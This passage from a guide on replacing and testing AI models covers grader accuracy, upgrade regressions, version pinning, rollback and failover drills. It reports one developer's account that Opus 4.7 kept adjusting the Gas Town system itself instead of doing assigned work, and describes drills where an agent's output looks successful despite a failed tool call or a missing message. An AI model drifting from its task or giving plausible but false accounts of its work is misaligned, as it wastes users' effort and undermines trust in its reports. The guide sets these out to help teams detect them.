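6. Choose from the rest by region, features and price.

Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most work and Nova 2 Lite for jobs that involve files. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest accuracy, but it cost more and wasn't available in every region.

The third step was the hardest because automatic graders make mistakes, so three people graded a sample of answers by hand. On the company's own questions, the best automatic grader wrongly accepted 5 of the 14 answers that people had judged incorrect, and a widely used public grader accepted about 70% of them. By Casey and colleagues' method, an answer has about a 71% chance of being right if the best grader accepts it and about a 13% chance if it rejects it. Correcting for these errors shrinks a ten-point lead in the automatic score to about six points.

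That correction is debatable because it assumes that any given answer is as likely to be wrong as right, although people had judged 40 of the 54 sampled answers correct. A more common method divides the lead by the difference between the grader's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers (about 91% and 38%), which would raise a ten-point lead to 19 points. The same model leads under both methods, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Casey and colleagues estimate that Qwen3-32B beat the old model by 9.8 points on the company's questions, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2.

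They also tried adapting the prompt for Nova 2 Lite by hand, with Amazon's automatic tool, and with a program that searches for better wording. None of the new prompts was clearly better than the one written for Claude 3 Haiku, and the one from Amazon's tool did slightly worse on a public set of questions.

The old prompt mostly carried over, but nobody could have known beforehand which models it would work with. It produced badly formatted output with three models and lowered Nova Micro's accuracy by about nine points. The tests were also small and entirely in English, although the service supports several languages, and the paper gives no results from after the switch. Replacing the model in a coding agent is harder than in this service, because an agent takes many steps and each depends on the last.

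### Upgrades that make things worse

A newer model from the same vendor can be worse at a particular job even if it is better in general. Steve Yegge built Gas Town, a system for running many coding agents at once. He says it worked brilliantly up to Opus 4.6 but failed with Opus 4.7, because the new model always had "just two more things" to adjust in Gas Town itself and never got to the real work (quoted in Willison, 2026).

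This is one developer's account, without measurements. Yegge says Gas Town had other problems too, and he only used it to build itself, so it had no outside project with a clear end. Still, a benchmark that scores finished tasks could easily miss this behavior. To test for it, an answer key can include a task that is already complete, where the correct result is to change nothing.

Anthropic added Opus 4.7 to Claude Code on 16 April 2026, the same day it added the instruction to keep answers short, so anyone who upgraded that day changed the model and the harness together. A user whose work got worse that week had no simple way to tell which change was responsible. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later, and Yegge says the habit never went away, so the instruction can't be the main explanation.

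*AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), recommends changing one thing at a time by first running the new model with the old prompts, then revising the prompts and testing again. It suggests starting with past failures that were fixed by rewording a prompt, because the fix may not work with a different model. This is advice rather than a measured result, but the events of April support it.

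Vendors' tests can miss problems, so users still need to run their own. Anthropic had tested the short-answer instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. It found the 3% drop only after the complaints, when engineers removed lines from the standing instructions one by one and ran a broader set of tests. Some of its staff had also been using a different build from the public one. Anthropic now promises to test every change to the standing instructions on each model and to release riskier changes gradually.

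A decline in quality sometimes has several causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation at OpenAI after users complained that Codex had become worse. The team found slightly poorer results on some older hardware, a loss of accuracy when the harness summarised a long conversation several times, and a bug that made answers switch language in under 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more outside tools over time, and simpler set-ups did better in the team's tests, so some users may have caused part of the decline themselves.

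### What a pinned version protects

Pinning a version protects only against the vendor putting a different model behind the same name. The user has to check whether a name is fixed. OpenAI's "chat-latest" changes with the model in ChatGPT, most recently on 7 October 2026, and OpenAI recommends other models for production. According to Anthropic's documentation, since the 4.6 generation, a name without a date, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", refers to one fixed model. The earlier name "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the newest dated version of that model.

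| What changes | Example | Does pinning the model help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behind a moving name | "chat-latest" in October 2026 | Yes | Testing the new model first |
| A default in the harness | Claude Code's reasoning effort in March 2026 | No | Setting the value explicitly |
| The harness's standing instructions | The limit on answer length in April 2026 | No | Returning to an earlier release |
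| The vendor's servers | Misdirected Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025 | No | Reaching the model through another cloud |
| The user's own tools and prompts | Extra tools connected to Codex | No | Keeping the settings in version control |
| The model's availability | Any retirement | No | A tested replacement |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the server fault to a routing error that, from 5 August 2025, sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. A routine load-balancing change then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. The model's name never changed, and Anthropic's tests missed the problem.

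Amazon's cloud had the same fault, but it never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there. A team that can reach a model by two routes can run the same tasks through both. If only one route gives poor results, the cause is more likely to be the servers than the model.

The 2026 faults show why pinning the model isn't enough. Between 4 March and 20 April, at least one of Anthropic's three harmful changes was in effect on all but about six days, even for someone who used Opus 4.6 throughout. Not every session was affected, and users could have avoided one fault by setting the reasoning effort to "high", but most kept the lower default even after Anthropic added notices about it.

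A team should save a record of each set-up that passes its tests, including the model version, the harness release, the prompts and context files, the reasoning effort, the permission settings and the versions of any connected tools. Keeping this record in the repository lets the team restore the whole set-up together.

A frozen harness doesn't get later security fixes. A sensible compromise is to turn off automatic updates, test each security release against the answer key within a day or two, and install it if the results are no worse than before.

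### Going back to the old set-up

Rolling back means restoring the last complete set-up that passed. The team should decide before the upgrade what will trigger a rollback, because people who have spent a week trying to make the new model work may be reluctant to give it up. A reasonable rule is to roll back after any unapproved action that affects customers, or if the new model fails two more tasks than the old one. If the upgrade was released in stages, fewer people will have seen the fault.

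It is quicker to restore the old model, harness and prompts together and look for the cause afterwards. The team can then reintroduce the new versions one at a time on a test copy until the fault returns.

Switching back to the old model doesn't undo what the new one wrote. The new model may have changed context files or saved notes as memory, and experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up habits from its predecessor's record. Someone should review those files and restore earlier versions where necessary. Reversing database changes requires the recovery tools described earlier.

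A rollback also works only while the vendor still offers the old model, so a team that waits until the retirement date to switch can't go back. With 60 days' notice, a team could test in the first two weeks, switch in the third, and still have more than a month to roll back.

### A practice drill

A drill removes the main model while it is still available, to find out what breaks without it. In *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, Kondratiuk describes first trying this on the morning after the June shutdown. Kondratiuk had assumed for months that a second vendor's model could take over, but had never tried it. The test job turned a written specification into a list of engineering tasks.

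The prompt was a single short line, and the backup model produced vague, unstructured output until Kondratiuk spent about twenty minutes rewriting the prompt to specify the format and rules. Verint's prompt already specified its format, which may be why it carried over so much better.

The second fault was harder to see. One step called a tool to fetch live data, but the backup model formatted the call differently and nothing happened. The output looked plausible but used old data, and the status stayed green with no error. Kondratiuk noticed only because the exercise was meant to find trouble, and now requires a log of what each fallback did. This is a single anecdote without published logs, and a moderator on the site thought an AI tool had helped write it. But the fault is believable, since vendors use different formats for tool calls.

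The veterinary practice from the earlier example could run a drill like this in an afternoon:

1. **Prepare a test copy.** Connect it to a dummy outbox so that no pet owner receives a message. Add a new appointment that morning, so that a model using old data will give the wrong answer.

2. **Remove the main model.** Revoke its key in the test copy. Selecting another model in the settings isn't enough, because a forgotten job may still call the old one. With the key gone, that job should fail where the developer can see it.

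3. **Switch to the backup.** Have someone follow the written failover steps without help, and time them.

4. **Run the answer key.** Use new sessions, as in the cold-start test, and the same tasks that the main model has passed.

5. **Check the results themselves.** Count the messages in the outbox and compare the recipients with the database. Then read the log of tool calls. If the agent reports 18 reminders and the outbox holds 17, the missing one may be that morning's appointment. An agent that gives the right answer without making the required call should fail too, because it may have guessed.

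6. **Cause a fault.** Make the message service return an error, then an empty reply. Badagi and colleagues recommend a separate test for each way the system is supposed to recover.

7. **Record each repair.** Write down what failed, what fixed it and how long that took. Commit the changes and run the whole key again.

8. **Return to the main model.** Test it as well, because a prompt rewritten for the backup may now work less well with the original.

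The one-page repair plan described earlier can also note which jobs can wait and when someone last tested each fallback, as Kondratiuk's own list does. Only the jobs that can't wait need a full drill, so the practice would include its evening reminders in the drill but could leave out a monthly newsletter.

### How many passes are enough

A model can pass every run of a short test and still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails a fraction *p* of the time and the runs are independent, its chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence. This is roughly 3/*n*.

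| Test result | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures a year in a nightly job at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 21.6% | 79 |
| 20 of 20 | 13.9% | 51 |
| 60 of 60 | 4.9% | 18 |
| 299 of 299 | 1.0% | 4 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than these limits, but after 20 passes, a team can't promise that the backup will work more than about 86% of the time.

Repeating a few tasks gives less assurance than testing many different ones. Suppose the veterinary practice runs its six tasks ten times each and the new model passes all 60 runs. The 4.9% limit then applies only to that mix of tasks. For any one task, ten passes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, and the test doesn't measure how the model handles tasks nobody thought to include.

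Comparing two models takes even more runs. If the old model passes all 20 tasks and the new one passes 17, the difference could still be chance. If the two were equally good and three of the 40 runs failed, all three failures would fall to the new model about 12% of the time. The team can learn more from reading the failures than from comparing totals. Three badly worded messages may be tolerable, but a single message to an owner who opted out is a reason to stop, whatever the score.

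Most small teams won't run 299 tests by hand. They can automate the harmless tasks and run those often, then limit the dangerous ones in other ways. For example, if a person has to check the evening's messages before releasing them, a backup model that fails one time in 20 is only a nuisance.

### How often to practise

Nobody seems to have measured how often drills are worth the effort. That depends on how quickly new faults build up on the backup, how often a team has to switch to it without warning, and how much harm each undiscovered fault does during the switch.

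Suppose a new fault appears every six months on average and each drill finds all existing faults. If the main model disappears at a random moment, a team that drills yearly will have an average of one undiscovered fault, and a team that drills quarterly will have 0.25. Suppose also that a forced switch happens every two years on average and each undiscovered fault then adds ten hours of work. Drilling quarterly instead of yearly saves 0.75 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.75 hours a year but requires three more drills, so it is worthwhile only if each drill takes less than 1.25 hours.

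All of those inputs are guesses. Scheduled retirements happen often enough to plan around, but they are a weak reason to run surprise drills because a team can test the replacement during the notice period. The harm from a fault also varies widely. Kondratiuk's prompt took twenty minutes to fix, while the stale data could have led someone to a bad decision weeks later.

Better evidence would start with drill records from a few hundred services, including drills that found nothing. Each record would list the hours spent, the faults found, and when and why each fault arose. Researchers could then randomly assign similar services to monthly, quarterly, yearly or no drills. To test the effect, they could remove the main model from a test copy of each service without warning, then compare recovery times and the number of unnoticed wrong results.

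The dates of the faults would also show whether to run drills on a fixed schedule. If most faults appear after a new model, a harness update or a tool change, a short drill after each of those changes would find them sooner than a long quarterly drill.
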